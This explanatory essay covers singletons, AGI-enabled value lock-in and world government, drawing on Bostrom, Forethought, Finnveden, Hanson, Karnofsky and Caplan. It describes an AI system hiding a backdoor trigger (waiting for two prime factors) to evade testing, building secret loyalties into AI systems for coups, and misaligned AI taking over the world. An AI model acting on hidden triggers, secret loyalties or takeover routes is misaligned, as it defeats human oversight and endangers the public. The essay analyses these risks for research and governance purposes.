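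The temporary arrangement follows Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). Intelsat was founded as an international organisation to run communications satellites, and its members agreed to renegotiate its structure after some years. Fixed votes matter because AGI could make rapid population growth possible. A country of 10 million people whose population doubled every week by adding digital citizens would overtake a country of 300 million in five weeks. Weighting the votes by size prevents small countries from having far more power per person than large ones, but the fixed weights could become very unfair if populations later changed a great deal.

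Restricting membership to democracies is the most controversial feature. In a survey of 24 countries, 64 per cent of respondents approved of government by a strong leader or by the armed forces, compared with 31 per cent in the countries most likely to join. MacAskill and Hadshar add that most of the gain in moral diversity comes from avoiding rule by one person, though the billions of people left out might not accept this reasoning. Going from one ruler to 100 million voters increases the number of people represented 100-million-fold, while including all 8 billion people increases it only another 80-fold.

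The coalition's size would protect its members from a dictator, but it would also make the project harder for outsiders to resist, so they would have to trust its guarantees. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that the United States and China could agree in advance that whichever of them won the race to superintelligence would respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. The winner would later have no incentive to keep this or any other promise to share a decisive lead, so the members would need to bind themselves beforehand, perhaps by building the promise into the AI. The plan to renegotiate the temporary arrangement has the same weakness.

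MacAskill and Hadshar describe their note as closer to work in progress than Forethought's usual publications, and they do not currently plan to continue this line of research.

### What could prevent a singleton

Technologies such as better surveillance and reliable lie detection would help a singleton form. Bostrom thinks cryptography could have the opposite effect as more of life and the economy moves online, because a central authority would find it harder to control activity that nobody else can read. For example, it might be unable to find uploads secretly copying themselves on encrypted computers. But cryptography can also help states prove that they are keeping a treaty, so it is less of an obstacle to a singleton based on agreement.

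Settling space could prevent a singleton if independent colonies spread beyond any common authority's control. Jebari and Adler note that Deudney also expects a system of mutual restraint to be stable at least as long as Earth is the only geopolitical actor. Colonies that shared an enforceable code might still form a singleton, but someone would have to establish the code before they left.

The likelihood of a singleton depends partly on whether one forms before extinction or uncontrolled settlement rules it out. Let *s* be the rate per century at which a singleton might form, and *d* the rate at which either of those events might prevent it. If both rates stay constant, the probability that a singleton eventually forms is *s*/(*s* + *d*). With *s* at 1 per cent and *d* at 0.5 per cent, it is two thirds. But if *d* matched Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of disaster per century, the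 probability would be only about 5 per cent.

On this model, Bostrom's view is correct only if *s* is greater than *d*. The rates are unlikely to stay constant, since a technology such as AGI could sharply increase both within a few years. Some disasters, such as an AI system taking over the world, would also create a singleton, so not every catastrophe counts against the hypothesis.

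## Could a world order last for millions of years?

If an institution's risk of collapse is the same every year, that risk must be about 7 in 10 million for the institution to have an even chance of lasting a million years. This is the value of *r* that solves (1 − *r*)<sup>1,000,000</sup> = 0.5. At a risk of 0.1 per cent a year, the institution has a 37 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years and practically no chance of lasting a million.

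The result is very different if the risk keeps falling. Suppose it starts at 0.1 per cent a year and halves every century. The yearly risks add up to about 0.1 in the first century, 0.05 in the second and 0.025 in the third, and come to 0.2 over all time. The chance of never collapsing is therefore *e*<sup>−0.2</sup>, or about 82 per cent.

As with the risk of disloyal colonies, a slower fall in the risk of collapse would delay collapse but not prevent it. Suppose the chance of collapse in each century is 10 per cent divided by the century's number, so 10 per cent in the first, 5 per cent in the second and about 3.3 per cent in the third. The institution then has a 37 per cent chance of lasting a million years and a 19 per cent chance of lasting a billion.

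*The vulnerability of aging states* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2023) found that a pre-modern state's risk of ending rose over its first 200 years and then levelled off. The data covered 324 states over five millennia, a few of which lasted for thousands of years. But a risk that levels off above zero ends every state eventually, so a world order that lasted for millions of years would have to differ from these states in some important way.

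Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) that institutions built on AGI could pursue almost any chosen set of values for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. The AI would need only roughly human abilities. They argue that this would be technically feasible, and mostly leave aside whether anyone would do it or whether it would be good.

### Why past governments fell

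Finnveden and colleagues discuss four causes of past instability, one of which is foreign intervention. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years before Germany lost the Second World War, and the Aztec empire lasted about a century before Spanish invaders and their local allies destroyed it. Outsiders can also change a state without conquering it. Japan had almost given up guns during its isolation, but it rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853. A world government would avoid this cause of instability because there would be no foreign powers.

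Leaders also grow old and die, and their successors may want something different. The economist Bryan Caplan considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. However, an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg indicates that dictators who did not age would stay in power only four years longer on average. AI systems would not age, but Sandberg's result suggests that this alone would do little to keep a regime in power.

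New technologies can favour new values. Farming brought people into larger groups and probably made them more willing to accept hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism to spread. This source of change would disappear at technological maturity, when a civilisation has invented every major technology. It might mostly disappear earlier if one coalition were so far ahead that no invention could help a weak rival overtake it.

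The last cause is rebellion, which often succeeds because soldiers or police join the rebels or refuse to stop them. A government whose army and police were loyal AI systems would not have this weakness. Rebels would have to defeat its forces without help from defectors, which would be hopeless if those forces were strong enough.

These examples show that the fall of past governments is weak evidence about how long governments with AGI would last. But governments with AGI might fall for new reasons. For instance, an army of identical machines could share a fault that no human army ever had.

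### Storing values for a billion years

A written text preserves only part of what its authors wanted. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they would think about a moral problem created by a new technology. An institution with AGI could store whole minds, either uploads of its founders or AI systems that had discussed many unusual cases with them. MacAskill, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), compares this to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the American constitution, instead of relying on the Supreme Court.

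A stored mind is a long string of bits (ones and zeros), and radiation or faulty hardware occasionally flips one. The simplest protection is to keep several copies and take a majority vote on each bit. Suppose each copy of a bit has a probability *p* = 1 in 1,000 of being wrong, independently of the others. The vote among three copies is wrong only if at least two are wrong, which has a probability of 3*p*<sup>2</sup>(1 − *p*) + *p*<sup>3</sup>, or about 3 in a million. With five copies, at least three must be wrong, and the probability falls to about 10*p*<sup>3</sup>, or 1 in 100 million.

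In an online discussion of the paper, Finnveden and colleagues applied this method to a petabyte of data (a million gigabytes) kept for a billion years. They assumed that each bit has a 1.5 × 10<sup>−11</sup> chance of flipping each day, and that once a day the computer resets every group of copies to the value most of them hold.

| Copies of each bit | Chance of a wrong majority if *p* is 1 in 1,000 | A petabyte after a billion years |
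|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | Nearly every bit has flipped at least once |
| 3 | About 3 in a million | A million or more errors |
| 5 | About 1 in 100 million | A 99.99% chance of no errors |

Voting among copies in one computer does not help if an earthquake destroys the computer. The proposed solution is to keep the data at five sites. If each site has a 0.1 per cent chance of losing its data on any day, and the other sites restore it within a day, the data has about a 99.96 per cent chance of surviving for a billion years. The scheme takes 25 times as much storage as the original data. One reader asked whether this would put a civilisation at a disadvantage against its rivals. The reply was that the burden would be small if only a few crucial files, such as the minds of the main decision-makers, received this much protection.

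The figure for five sites depends heavily on the assumption that they fail independently. If there were a one in a trillion chance each day of a single event destroying all five, the chance of this happening within a billion years would be about 31 per cent. The scheme also needs a working civilisation to supply electricity and replace old hardware, since an abandoned hard drive may lose its magnetism.

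Formation Research, a group that studies lock-in risks, accepts that digital error correction could preserve values almost perfectly for a very long time. It adds that nobody has explicitly worked on the idea since the paper introduced it.

### Value drift

Error correction keeps a stored mind from changing, but the mind also has to act in the world, where it will learn new facts and encounter new arguments. These may change its goals even if the computer never makes an error. This is value drift, an unintended change over time in the goals that an agent or institution acts on.

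An AI system's values might be spread across many habits, intuitions and ways of thinking, as human values seem to be. That would make drift harder to prevent than if the system kept its goals in a separate file that learning never changed. Its goals may also be defined in terms of other concepts, such as "person" or "democracy", whose meaning could shift as it learned.

Finnveden and colleagues therefore propose ways to keep the institution stable even if individual AI systems sometimes drift. For an important decision, the institution could restart several copies of the original mind and describe the situation differently to each. If their verdicts depended on the order in which they heard the arguments, something irrelevant would be influencing them. Less-informed copies could also supervise better-informed ones. If an experienced copy reached a conclusion that the original mind would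 recognise as a betrayal, the institution could reset that copy.

Everyday work would require similar checks. Engineers, for instance, have to think about a problem for a long time, which gives their values time to change. Copies that had spent much less time on the problem could approve each new design. The institution could reset other workers frequently, as Shulman proposes for officials.

Testing might miss an AI system that behaves well until it sees an input the testers can't produce. For example, the system could wait for the two prime factors of a certain enormous number. It could check the factors by multiplying them, but there might be nobody who could find them for a test. The institution could supervise a system more closely whenever the system received such an unfamiliar input. It could also examine the system's internal workings for signs of hidden intentions, although nobody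 knows how well people will be able to interpret future AI systems.

A commenter raised a harder problem, which is that all of a civilisation's AI systems might share a flaw in reasoning. Suppose the civilisation has locked in the aim of producing as much happiness as possible, and one of its AI systems finds an argument for a design that seems to produce happiness twice as efficiently. The argument is wrong, but the shared flaw makes it convincing. A majority vote wouldn't catch the error, because every copy would make the same mistake. The original mind wouldn't notice it either if it had the same flaw.

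Finnveden and colleagues broadly agreed that a civilisation would face this problem if it kept thinking about its values. A sufficiently cautious institution could avoid it by banning nearly all its AI systems from anything resembling philosophy, though they thought this a bad idea. The commenter replied that new technologies often raise philosophical questions, such as how to use them safely, so stopping philosophy might be impossible without stopping technology. If the only way to achieve stability wasted 99 per cent of what the universe could offer, that loss would matter more than whether stability was feasible.

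In *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?*, Tomasik is unsure whether anyone will solve value drift, but leans towards thinking the problem is very difficult. A future civilisation might be a society of many interacting systems with no single set of goals to protect. Digital minds are also easier to edit than human brains, so without strong safeguards AGI could make values change faster.

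Self-improvement is particularly dangerous. Tomasik quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that an AI system that can't prove its changes are correct is almost certain to go wrong over a billion modifications. For an even chance that its goals survive them all, each modification must have less than about a 7 in 10 billion chance of altering those goals. Tomasik doubts that engineers could prove changes correct in the learning systems that seem most likely to lead to AGI.

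Resetting stops small changes from accumulating, but an institution that wanted better minds would eventually have to replace the mind it resets to. Stability is therefore much easier for an institution willing to stop improving its minds.

### Natural disasters

Toby Ord puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from natural causes at about 1 in 10,000 this century. If this risk stayed constant, it would by itself reduce the chance of lasting a million years to 37 per cent. An even chance of lasting a billion years would require a risk about 1,400 times lower.

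*AGI and Lock-in* argues that a civilisation run by AI systems would be much safer from natural threats than a human one. Diseases would not harm its machines. Asteroids and supervolcanoes threaten the whole world mainly because the dust they throw up would block sunlight for years and kill the plants that people and animals depend on. Machines could run on nuclear power or stored energy until the dust settled. A large enough asteroid could melt the Earth's surface, but none that large has hit in the last 100 million years, and an advanced civilisation could probably deflect one.

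The institution could not stay on Earth forever. Plants and animals will probably die out in one to two billion years as the Sun changes, and the Sun may swallow the planet in seven to eight billion. The institution could survive by moving to a few nearby star systems, which could exchange messages within several years. If it spread further, each colony would have to keep the original values on its own, and colonies that later met could settle differences by a procedure chosen before they left.

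### Rivals and rebels

An intelligent opponent is more dangerous than an asteroid because it can look for weaknesses. Finnveden and colleagues consider only a "dominant institution", one that already has uncontested military and economic power, can build as many loyal AI systems as it needs and is determined to survive.

Such an institution could have loyal AI systems do all its essential work, from producing energy to commanding the army, so nobody could bring it down by going on strike. Opponents would have to attack it, which it could prevent by assigning an AI system to watch each person or untrusted AI. Since a watcher may not understand a much cleverer AI, the institution might also have to ban any AI more advanced than its own.

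In 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent enough processors to match, by a rough estimate, the computing power of a human brain. At that price, watching one person day and night would cost $87,600 a year, and watching eight billion people would cost about $700 trillion, roughly seven times the world's output. Computing has become between 6 and 300 times cheaper each decade. At the slowest rate, the annual cost after 20 years would be about $2,400 per person, which adds up to around a fifth of the world's 2022 output. The claim that total surveillance would take only a small part of the economy therefore depends on faster progress or a much richer world, both of which AGI might bring.

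The institution might not need to watch everyone closely. It would mainly have to stop others from building military power or leaving for parts of space it did not control. Ideas would be less dangerous to it than to a human dictatorship, because a popular movement could not win over an army of loyal machines. However, an argument that could change the machines' own values would still be a threat. Finnveden and colleagues are most uncertain about cybersecurity, since a single hack might do more damage in a centralised world than in a divided one.

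Aliens are the main exception to the argument, because they might already be stronger than the institution when the two meet. The best models that Finnveden and colleagues know of suggest that such an encounter is probably billions of years away. After about 150 billion years, the expansion of the universe would prevent outsiders from reaching the institution.

### Threats that nobody can prevent

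By definition, a singleton can prevent any threat to its existence and supremacy. *Singletons and universal inevitable threats* (2018), a post on the blog Technically Exists, questions whether anything could have this power. It defines a universal inevitable threat as one that would eventually eliminate every possible agency, whatever the agency did. An agency might delay such a threat but could not prevent it.

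The end of the universe is the most likely example of a universal inevitable threat. The universe may run out of usable energy, expand until it tears everything apart, or collapse. It might also be in an unstable state that could change. The change would spread at the speed of light, so nobody could see it coming or escape. If even one such threat exists, no agency meets Bostrom's definition as he worded it.

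The objection is correct if "any threats" includes the laws of physics, but it barely weakens the idea of a singleton. One could limit the definition to threats from other agents and natural threats that some agency could prevent. A world order that lasted until the universe ran out of energy would still have solved every coordination problem that arose before then. Finnveden and colleagues likewise treat the end of usable resources as a limit on their claim. They add that scientists have studied the universe for only a few hundred years, so nobody can be very confident about what will happen to it in the next trillion years.

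### How confident are the authors?

The argument fails if any of its main steps fails, and Finnveden and colleagues are not equally confident in all of them.

| Step | Their confidence |
|---|---|
| Storing detailed values without losing information | Seems solid |
| Building AI systems that share the chosen values | Less certain, but probably possible with enough time and effort |
| Preventing those values from drifting | More likely than not for internal causes of drift |
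| Surviving disasters and suppressing rivals, once dominant | Seems solid, except against aliens |

They are especially confident that a society could stay stable for a few million years on Earth, because a civilisation could last that long without making any progress. They think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years if it met no aliens, and they consider their estimate of at least a 20 per cent chance fairly robust.

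The argument depends heavily on two assumptions. One is that someone solves the alignment problem, which is how to build AI systems that pursue the goals their makers intend. Finnveden and colleagues argue that lock-in requires solving only an easy version of this problem. The AI need not be superintelligent, its values need only be close to what its makers wanted, and the makers could use slow and expensive methods because they would have no competitors.

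The other is that the institution is already dominant. Such an institution could spend centuries on alignment, but it would have to gain control of the world before anyone released a dangerous AI. If developers failed to solve alignment in time, Finnveden and colleagues expect that AI systems with unintended goals would probably end up ruling the world.

### Hanson's doubts

Robin Hanson doubts that living for ever would keep anyone's values the same. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), he replies to MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, which warned that someone might use AGI to take over the world and fix its values permanently. He points out that firms, cities and nations are roughly immortal, yet their values often change greatly, and that people also change their values during their lives. Software can last for ever in principle, but in practice it decays.

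Immortality does not bring power either, since immortal beings could keep competing with one another. Hanson thinks a takeover would need something like "foom", in which one AI system improves itself so quickly that it outpaces the rest of the world. He has long been sceptical of this. He estimates that even a power that took over the Earth would face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years.

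*AGI and Lock-in* partly answers Hanson's scepticism. Its argument combines immortality with resets, tests and supervision, which firms and cities cannot apply to their members' minds. It also doesn't require foom, a very rapid jump in one AI's abilities, because most of the world's powers could agree to create the institution together. Hanson's scepticism is therefore a better reason to think lock-in is unlikely than to think it is impossible.

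His point about decay is harder to answer. In *Will World Government Rot?*, he observes that programmers keep adding features to large software systems and adapting them to new hardware. The parts come to depend on one another in more ways, which makes each change more difficult. Programmers can reorganise the code to slow this down, but they almost always end up replacing the whole system. Legal systems also become more tangled over time, and the emperor Justinian had to restructure and simplify Roman law. Old firms grow more slowly than young ones, and empires rise and fall.

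Other systems keep improving. Life on Earth has accumulated innovations for billions of years, although individual organisms age and die. Industries with many competing firms also keep innovating, much more than those with only a few. Hanson leaves open which kind of system a world government would resemble, but suggests that a simple government made of separate parts might decay less.

Evidence on old states gives his worry some support. Timothy Kohler, an archaeologist who worked on the study, said in Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023) that droughts and other disasters are often only triggers. Whether they bring a society down depends on what is happening inside it. If so, back-up copies and asteroid defences would not be enough to make a world order last.

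Much of this decay seems to come from repeated adaptation to new conditions. An institution that stopped all change would have less to adapt to, and could keep restoring its old software. One that kept growing might occasionally rewrite its software from scratch and have the original minds check the new version, though this would work only if those minds could still understand it.

Hanson also describes a world government that might last. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, he says world governments of the existing kinds probably would not survive for long. But he fears one that used futarchy, his proposal that people choose a government's goals and betting markets predict which policies will achieve them. If its goal were to preserve itself for as long as possible while keeping residents content, it might suppress its rivals very effectively as the population slowly shrank towards extinction.

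### Karnofsky on competition

Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that this could be the most important century in history, called lock-in one of the weakest parts of his case. *Weak point in "most important century"* lists several sources of change that technology could reduce, including death, the replacement of one generation by the next, natural events and governments' limited control over what happens in their territory. Rulers may also stop wanting change once there is little left to improve.

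Karnofsky thinks technology is less likely to end competition between societies. Even a government with complete control of its own population could be attacked from outside. He thinks this competition might end if the first country to develop advanced AI took over, if the major powers agreed to divide up the galaxy, or if settlements in space were easy enough to defend.

Karnofsky's main doubt is about whether a singleton will form. It is less of a problem for the claim that one could last, because an established singleton has no outside competitors within reach. If competition continued, he thinks the result might be just as predictable, with hard-working, aggressive digital beings filling most of the galaxy. A third possibility is a world that remains free and unpredictable, perhaps because people have deliberately prevented the other two outcomes.

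Such an open world would be difficult to maintain. Karnofsky notes that a society that rejects lock-in can always reverse that choice, whereas one that favours lock-in might make itself permanent within a few years. If an open society had a 0.1 per cent chance of locking itself in each century, it would have a 63 per cent chance of doing so within 100,000 years. Tomasik compares the process to a golf ball rolling around a course until it falls into a hole.

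This argument requires the chance of lock-in to stay above some minimum. A society could reduce that chance through constitutional safeguards, but safeguards that worked forever would be a form of lock-in too. The argument also assumes that a completely stable state exists. If every regime decays, as Hanson suspects, no lock-in would be permanent. Karnofsky says he is far from confident in his reasoning about lock-in.

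### Lock-in escape velocity

A government would not need the technology for permanent control when it first took power. It could repeatedly use its present security to gain a longer period of security, a process MacAskill calls "lock-in escape velocity". For example, if the leaders of a new world government will very probably stay in power for 10 years, they could use that time to make another 20 very likely, and then use those 20 to secure the next 40. If each stage kept doubling in length, 17 stages would last more than a million years, and 27 would last more than a billion.

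Whether the government lasts depends on how the risk of failure changes from one stage to the next. If every stage has a 5 per cent chance of failure, the government will eventually fail, with a 42 per cent chance of completing 17 stages and a 25 per cent chance of completing 27. If the risk starts at 5 per cent and halves with each stage, the chance of never failing is about 90 per cent.

Finnveden and colleagues similarly argue that an institution could become stable gradually, spreading the work over many years and improving its methods as it learned. It would not have to decide at the start exactly what to make permanent. *Persistent Path-Dependence* suggests that the world might begin by committing only to a few minimal moral norms, which could then lead to more and more lock-in.

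MacAskill thinks AGI would give leaders strong reasons to start entrenching their regimes. New weapons and ideologies might appear so quickly that a government would need widespread surveillance just to survive the next few years, and it could keep using the system afterwards. Leaders who expected to live indefinitely would also have a selfish reason to care about the distant future. The point of no return might therefore come long before anyone could build a permanent institution. MacAskill thinks the founders of the United States may even have passed it already, if their liberal values survive until an American government builds them into AI.

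Pre-modern states became more likely to fall as they aged over their first 200 years, but a government is likely to last for millions of years only if that risk declines. A world government would begin with human officials and ordinary institutions, and would have to reverse this pattern before it could rely on loyal machines. Even if it kept its power, its leaders' aims might change, and it could permanently establish values that its founders would have rejected.

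## What if the singleton is a bad one?

Bostrom says a major risk of creating a singleton is that it could turn out to be a bad one. States can also turn bad, but if a singleton does, the whole civilisation does too.

Suppose ten states of equal size each have a 10 per cent chance of falling under terrible rule, and a singleton has the same chance. On average, a tenth of humanity suffers in either world. But the chance that everyone suffers is 1 in 10 under the singleton, compared with 1 in 10 billion under ten states that fail independently. With ten states, the real chance is higher because movements such as fascism and communism spread across borders.

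### The loss of outside correctives

Bostrom points out that a bad singleton has no neighbours to correct it or limit the damage it does. If an ordinary state stagnates or adopts a ruinous economic system, other countries may overtake it, invade or intervene. Some of its people may emigrate, foreign technology may reach those who stay, and the example of a more successful society may inspire reform or revolution.

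Correctives matter mainly because they shorten bad periods. Suppose states turn bad at a rate of 0.1 per cent a year, and bad ones recover at a rate of 2 per cent a year. A bad period lasts 50 years on average, and in the long run a state is bad about 5 per cent of the time. A singleton that turns bad at the same rate but recovers at only 0.01 per cent a year stays bad for 10,000 years on average, and in the long run it is bad about 91 per cent of the time. To be bad as small a share of the time as the states, it would have to turn bad 200 times less often.

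In the Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case Against World Government*, the legal scholar Ilya Somin supports globalisation but opposes a world government, mainly because people harmed by its policies could not "vote with their feet" by emigrating.

Correcting a bad government from outside can be slow or terribly destructive. It took the deadliest war in history to remove the Nazis. A world that relies on invasion to correct bad governments also has to live with the risk of war, which is one of the main things a singleton could prevent.

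### Kant's soulless despotism

The philosopher Immanuel Kant made a version of this objection in *Perpetual Peace* in the 1790s. He thought separate states, even with the constant risk of war, were better than a universal monarchy formed when one power outgrew the rest. He argued that laws lose force as a government's territory grows, so a universal monarchy would become a "soulless despotism" and finally collapse into anarchy. He wanted states to form a federation, and hoped that trade and a balance between vigorous competitors would bring peace.

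Technology has probably made a world despotism easier to sustain and less likely to collapse into anarchy. Laws weakened with distance in Kant's time partly because orders took weeks to arrive and remote officials could ignore them. A modern government can communicate instantly and watch its officials from anywhere.

Kant also argued in *Perpetual Peace* that examples of good government prove nothing about the form of government. Titus and Marcus Aurelius governed Rome well, but Titus was succeeded by Domitian and Marcus Aurelius by Commodus. Kant thought a good constitution would have kept both successors out of power, because people already knew they were unfit. A singleton that starts with wise leaders faces the same risk of a bad successor each time it replaces them.

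### Why past totalitarian regimes ended

In *The totalitarian threat*, Bryan Caplan (2008) asks whether the worst governments of the twentieth century were bound to be short-lived. Totalitarian regimes tried to remake human nature through an official ideology, a single party, police terror and control of the economy. Caplan says they killed over 100 million civilians, including about 65 million in Maoist China.

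He argues that the communist regimes changed course because their leaders changed, not because their systems had proved unworkable. Stalin and Mao were very secure while they were starving millions of people to death, and reform began when conditions were comparatively good. Nikita Khrushchev, who came to power after Stalin, killed far fewer people and released most of the slave labourers. After Mao's death, Deng Xiaoping largely returned Chinese farming to private hands. Mikhail Gorbachev took over the Soviet Union in 1985, and his moderate reforms got out of control and ended in its collapse.

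Caplan thinks these successors moderated their regimes mainly because freer countries existed alongside them. Senior officials were the most likely to travel abroad and see that people there were richer and happier, and many lost faith in their own system. A regime could shield its future leaders from this by cutting itself off, as North Korea and communist Albania did. But it would then stop learning from other countries and might eventually become too weak to defend itself.

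A totalitarian world government would escape this dilemma. Its officials would have no better society to compare it with, and it could stagnate without falling behind anyone. Caplan suggests stagnation might even make the government more secure, because "avoid all change" is an easier rule to follow than "avoid all change that threatens the regime".

Caplan thinks better surveillance would do little to prolong a totalitarian regime, since jailing a few thousand dissidents a year was enough to keep the Soviet population afraid. The greater danger to the regime, in his view, comes from sceptics who hide their doubts until they reach the top. He therefore worries more about brain scans that could expose them, genetic screening for obedience, and medicine that would let a dictator live for ever.

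North Korea is a difficult case for his argument. It has passed power from father to son twice and lasted more than 75 years beside a much richer South Korea, so outside examples evidently do not always undermine a regime. But if a hereditary dictatorship can manage succession under those conditions, succession might be easier in a worldwide one.

A totalitarian singleton might also be bad at preventing the catastrophes a singleton is supposed to prevent. Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. Caplan explains that people in such regimes hesitate to report bad news because it sounds like disloyalty. Totalitarian governments did better once they recognised a problem they could solve by brute force, as when Stalin made nuclear weapons his overriding priority.

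### Caplan's estimate

Caplan estimates the probability that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and then last for at least a thousand.

| Condition | Probability |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| Genetic screening for personality becomes cheap and accurate, and parents decide how to use it | 3% |
| The same technology, with extensive government regulation | 10% |
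| The number of independent countries does not fall | 0.1% |
| The number of independent countries falls to one | 25% |

He admits that these figures involve guesswork. He bases them on his reading of a few regimes and counts the whole collapse of the Soviet bloc as basically a single observation. The large gap between the last two rows is also partly a matter of definition, since a world government could hardly emerge while the number of independent countries stayed the same.

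The 25 per cent figure is more informative, but it is hard to reconcile with the rest of the chapter. If the overall probability is 5 per cent, the chance that the number of countries falls to one is at most 20 per cent, because 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05. Yet Caplan writes that a world government seems likely to emerge gradually over a few centuries. If he thought this was 60 per cent likely, his overall estimate should be at least 15 per cent. His claims would be consistent if he expected countries to keep their formal independence under a world government.

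Bostrom suggested to Caplan in correspondence that a democratic world government might protect people from a totalitarian one better than the present system does. Caplan replied that any world government would start out democratic, but might decay once no free country remained as a safety valve. He thought it highly implausible that one country could conquer the world through a technological breakthrough, because modern communications would prevent it from keeping a monopoly on the technology for long enough.

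### Coups that need no supporters

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar take sudden seizures of power much more seriously in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They argue that the same loyal AI systems that could protect a government from rebellion could also help someone seize power. If these systems surpassed the best human experts and could control robots, one person or a very small group could take over even an established democracy.

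They describe three ways AI could make this easier. Leaders could openly replace human staff with AI systems loyal only to them. Someone could build secret loyalties into systems that appear to serve the public. Or a few people could have sole access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at strategy, persuasion, hacking or weapons design. Each can help bring about the others. For example, an executive whose research staff were all loyal AI systems could have them build secret loyalties into the next generation without any human noticing.

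If one country were far enough ahead in AI, the leaders of a coup there could take over the whole world. They could then do without human supporters and perhaps keep power indefinitely. This would remove both of the checks Caplan describes, since there would be no free countries left and no party through which a hidden sceptic could rise.

Forethought and Caplan disagree largely about how long a technological lead can last. Caplan expects discoveries to spread quickly. Forethought argues that the leading project might pull further ahead once AI could do the research, and might hide how capable its systems were. All three mechanisms require AI much more advanced than the systems of 2025, and the first two also require governments or armies to rely on it. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar consider the risk significant if nobody acts, but think countermeasures could make it very low.

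Power could also become concentrated without a coup, through the gradual disempowerment described earlier. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) explores what he calls a tail risk, in which elites that no longer need other people's labour see little reason to pay for public education or support a guaranteed income. He argues that people therefore need to ask both whether humans control AI and who controls the humans who do.

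### A single world culture

A singleton could also go wrong without a tyrant. In an interview, The Generalist's *Modern meditations*, Hanson argues that humanity has already lost much of its cultural variety. In the 1700s there were hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, which faced poverty, war and famine, and those whose habits served them badly tended to shrink or disappear. Nation states later absorbed the peasant cultures, and Hanson thinks a single world culture has now largely replaced the national ones.

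Hanson thinks selection among cultures is now weak, because few distinct ones are left and wealth and peace let almost any habit survive for a long time. Activists and fashions still change the world culture quickly, but nothing ensures that the changes help it last. He regards falling birth rates as a sign that the world culture has become less adaptive.

Falling birth rates alone are weak evidence for this, since they may also show that people have gained a choice they value. It is also unclear how uniform the world has become. People in different countries can eat the same food and watch the same films while disagreeing about religion, family and government.

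If Hanson is right, however, dividing the world into states does not guarantee that they will learn from one another's mistakes. He notes in *Will World Government Rot?* that policies on medicine, finance, nuclear power and other subjects have converged across countries, partly because officials belong to one international community and are reluctant to depart from its consensus. A singleton could make this worse by enforcing the consensus. But one that protected cultural differences might preserve more variety than 200 governments that copied one another.

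### Would the safeguards survive?

Defenders of a singleton can propose at least four safeguards, but a ruler strong enough to prevent any threat to his supremacy might be able to remove them.

Bostrom suggests that a good singleton could maintain many different societies. People could then move from a badly run region to a better one, and other regions could copy the better one's policies. This would restore several of the lost correctives as long as the central authority remained good. But a bad ruler could close the borders between regions or impose one system on all of them. If the regions were strong enough to stop him, the world order would not be a singleton by Bostrom's definition, because he would not be supreme. The regions of a singleton would therefore always depend to some extent on the centre's restraint.

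Even a singleton that only kept the peace would need the ability to defeat every challenger, and a later ruler could use that ability for other purposes. A machine with a short list of unchangeable rules, like the nightwatchmen proposed for space probes, would have no human ruler to abuse its power, but nobody could correct a mistake in the rules.

Dividing control among several people or institutions offers more protection, because it can stop a would-be ruler before he becomes supreme. Forethought recommends that no one person be able to direct enough military AI to stage a coup, that governments buy AI from several independent suppliers, and that legislators and auditors also have access to advanced systems. It accepts that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards. But removing some of them would require other people's consent, and the attempt might alert those people. Many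 leaders might also never try to seize power unless they came across an easy opportunity.

Suppose a ruler needs to control five separate offices to escape all restraint, and has a 20 per cent chance of capturing each one. If the chances are independent, his chance of capturing all five is 0.2<sup>5</sup>, or about 1 in 3,000. This is good protection against one attempt, but if somebody tried every decade, one of them would succeed after about 31,000 years on average, which is short compared with the lifespans some writers imagine for a singleton. And if all five offices relied on the same AI system, whoever controlled that system might capture them together.

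Time limits require the ruler to give up power while he still has it. By tradition, a Roman dictator served for no more than six months, but Julius Caesar became dictator for life in 44 BC. A limit is more credible if the ruler's means of enforcement also expire. For example, the singleton's machines could stop obeying it on a fixed date unless a separate assembly renews their authority. The ruler could still build machines without this restriction during his term, so other people would need to be able to inspect what he builds.

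Divided control therefore seems the most important of the four, since the others need someone besides the ruler to enforce them. All four can make a bad singleton less likely, but they would help little once one was securely in power.

### When is a singleton the better bet?

A simple calculation shows how good the odds would have to be. Let a good singleton be worth 1, a multipolar world *m* and a bad singleton *b*. If *p* is the probability that a singleton would be good, creating one has the higher expected value when

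*p* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *m*, or *p* > (*m* − *b*)/(1 − *b*).

If a good singleton is worth 1, a multipolar world 0.3 and a bad singleton 0, a singleton has the higher expected value when its chance of being good exceeds 30 per cent. If a bad singleton is worth −1, the threshold rises to 65 per cent. These values are illustrative.

| Value of a multipolar world | Threshold if a bad singleton is worth 0 | Threshold if it is worth −1 | Threshold if it is worth −5 |
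|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 55% | 85% |
| 0.3 | 30% | 65% | 88% |
| 0.6 | 60% | 80% | 93% |

If zero stands for extinction, the first column of thresholds assumes that a bad singleton is no worse than extinction. Caplan suggests that an eternity of totalitarianism might be worse than extinction, which would make its value negative. He also accepts that a small chance of totalitarianism is the lesser evil if humanity is doomed without decisive action. In the calculation, the multipolar world would then have a very low value.

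Many singletons would be neither good nor terrible. Suppose Caplan's 25 per cent is the chance that a singleton becomes totalitarian, that this outcome is worth −1, and that a multipolar world is worth 0.3. The other possible singletons would then have to be worth more than 0.73 on average for a singleton to have the higher expected value. A dull but peaceful world bureaucracy might be worth less than that.

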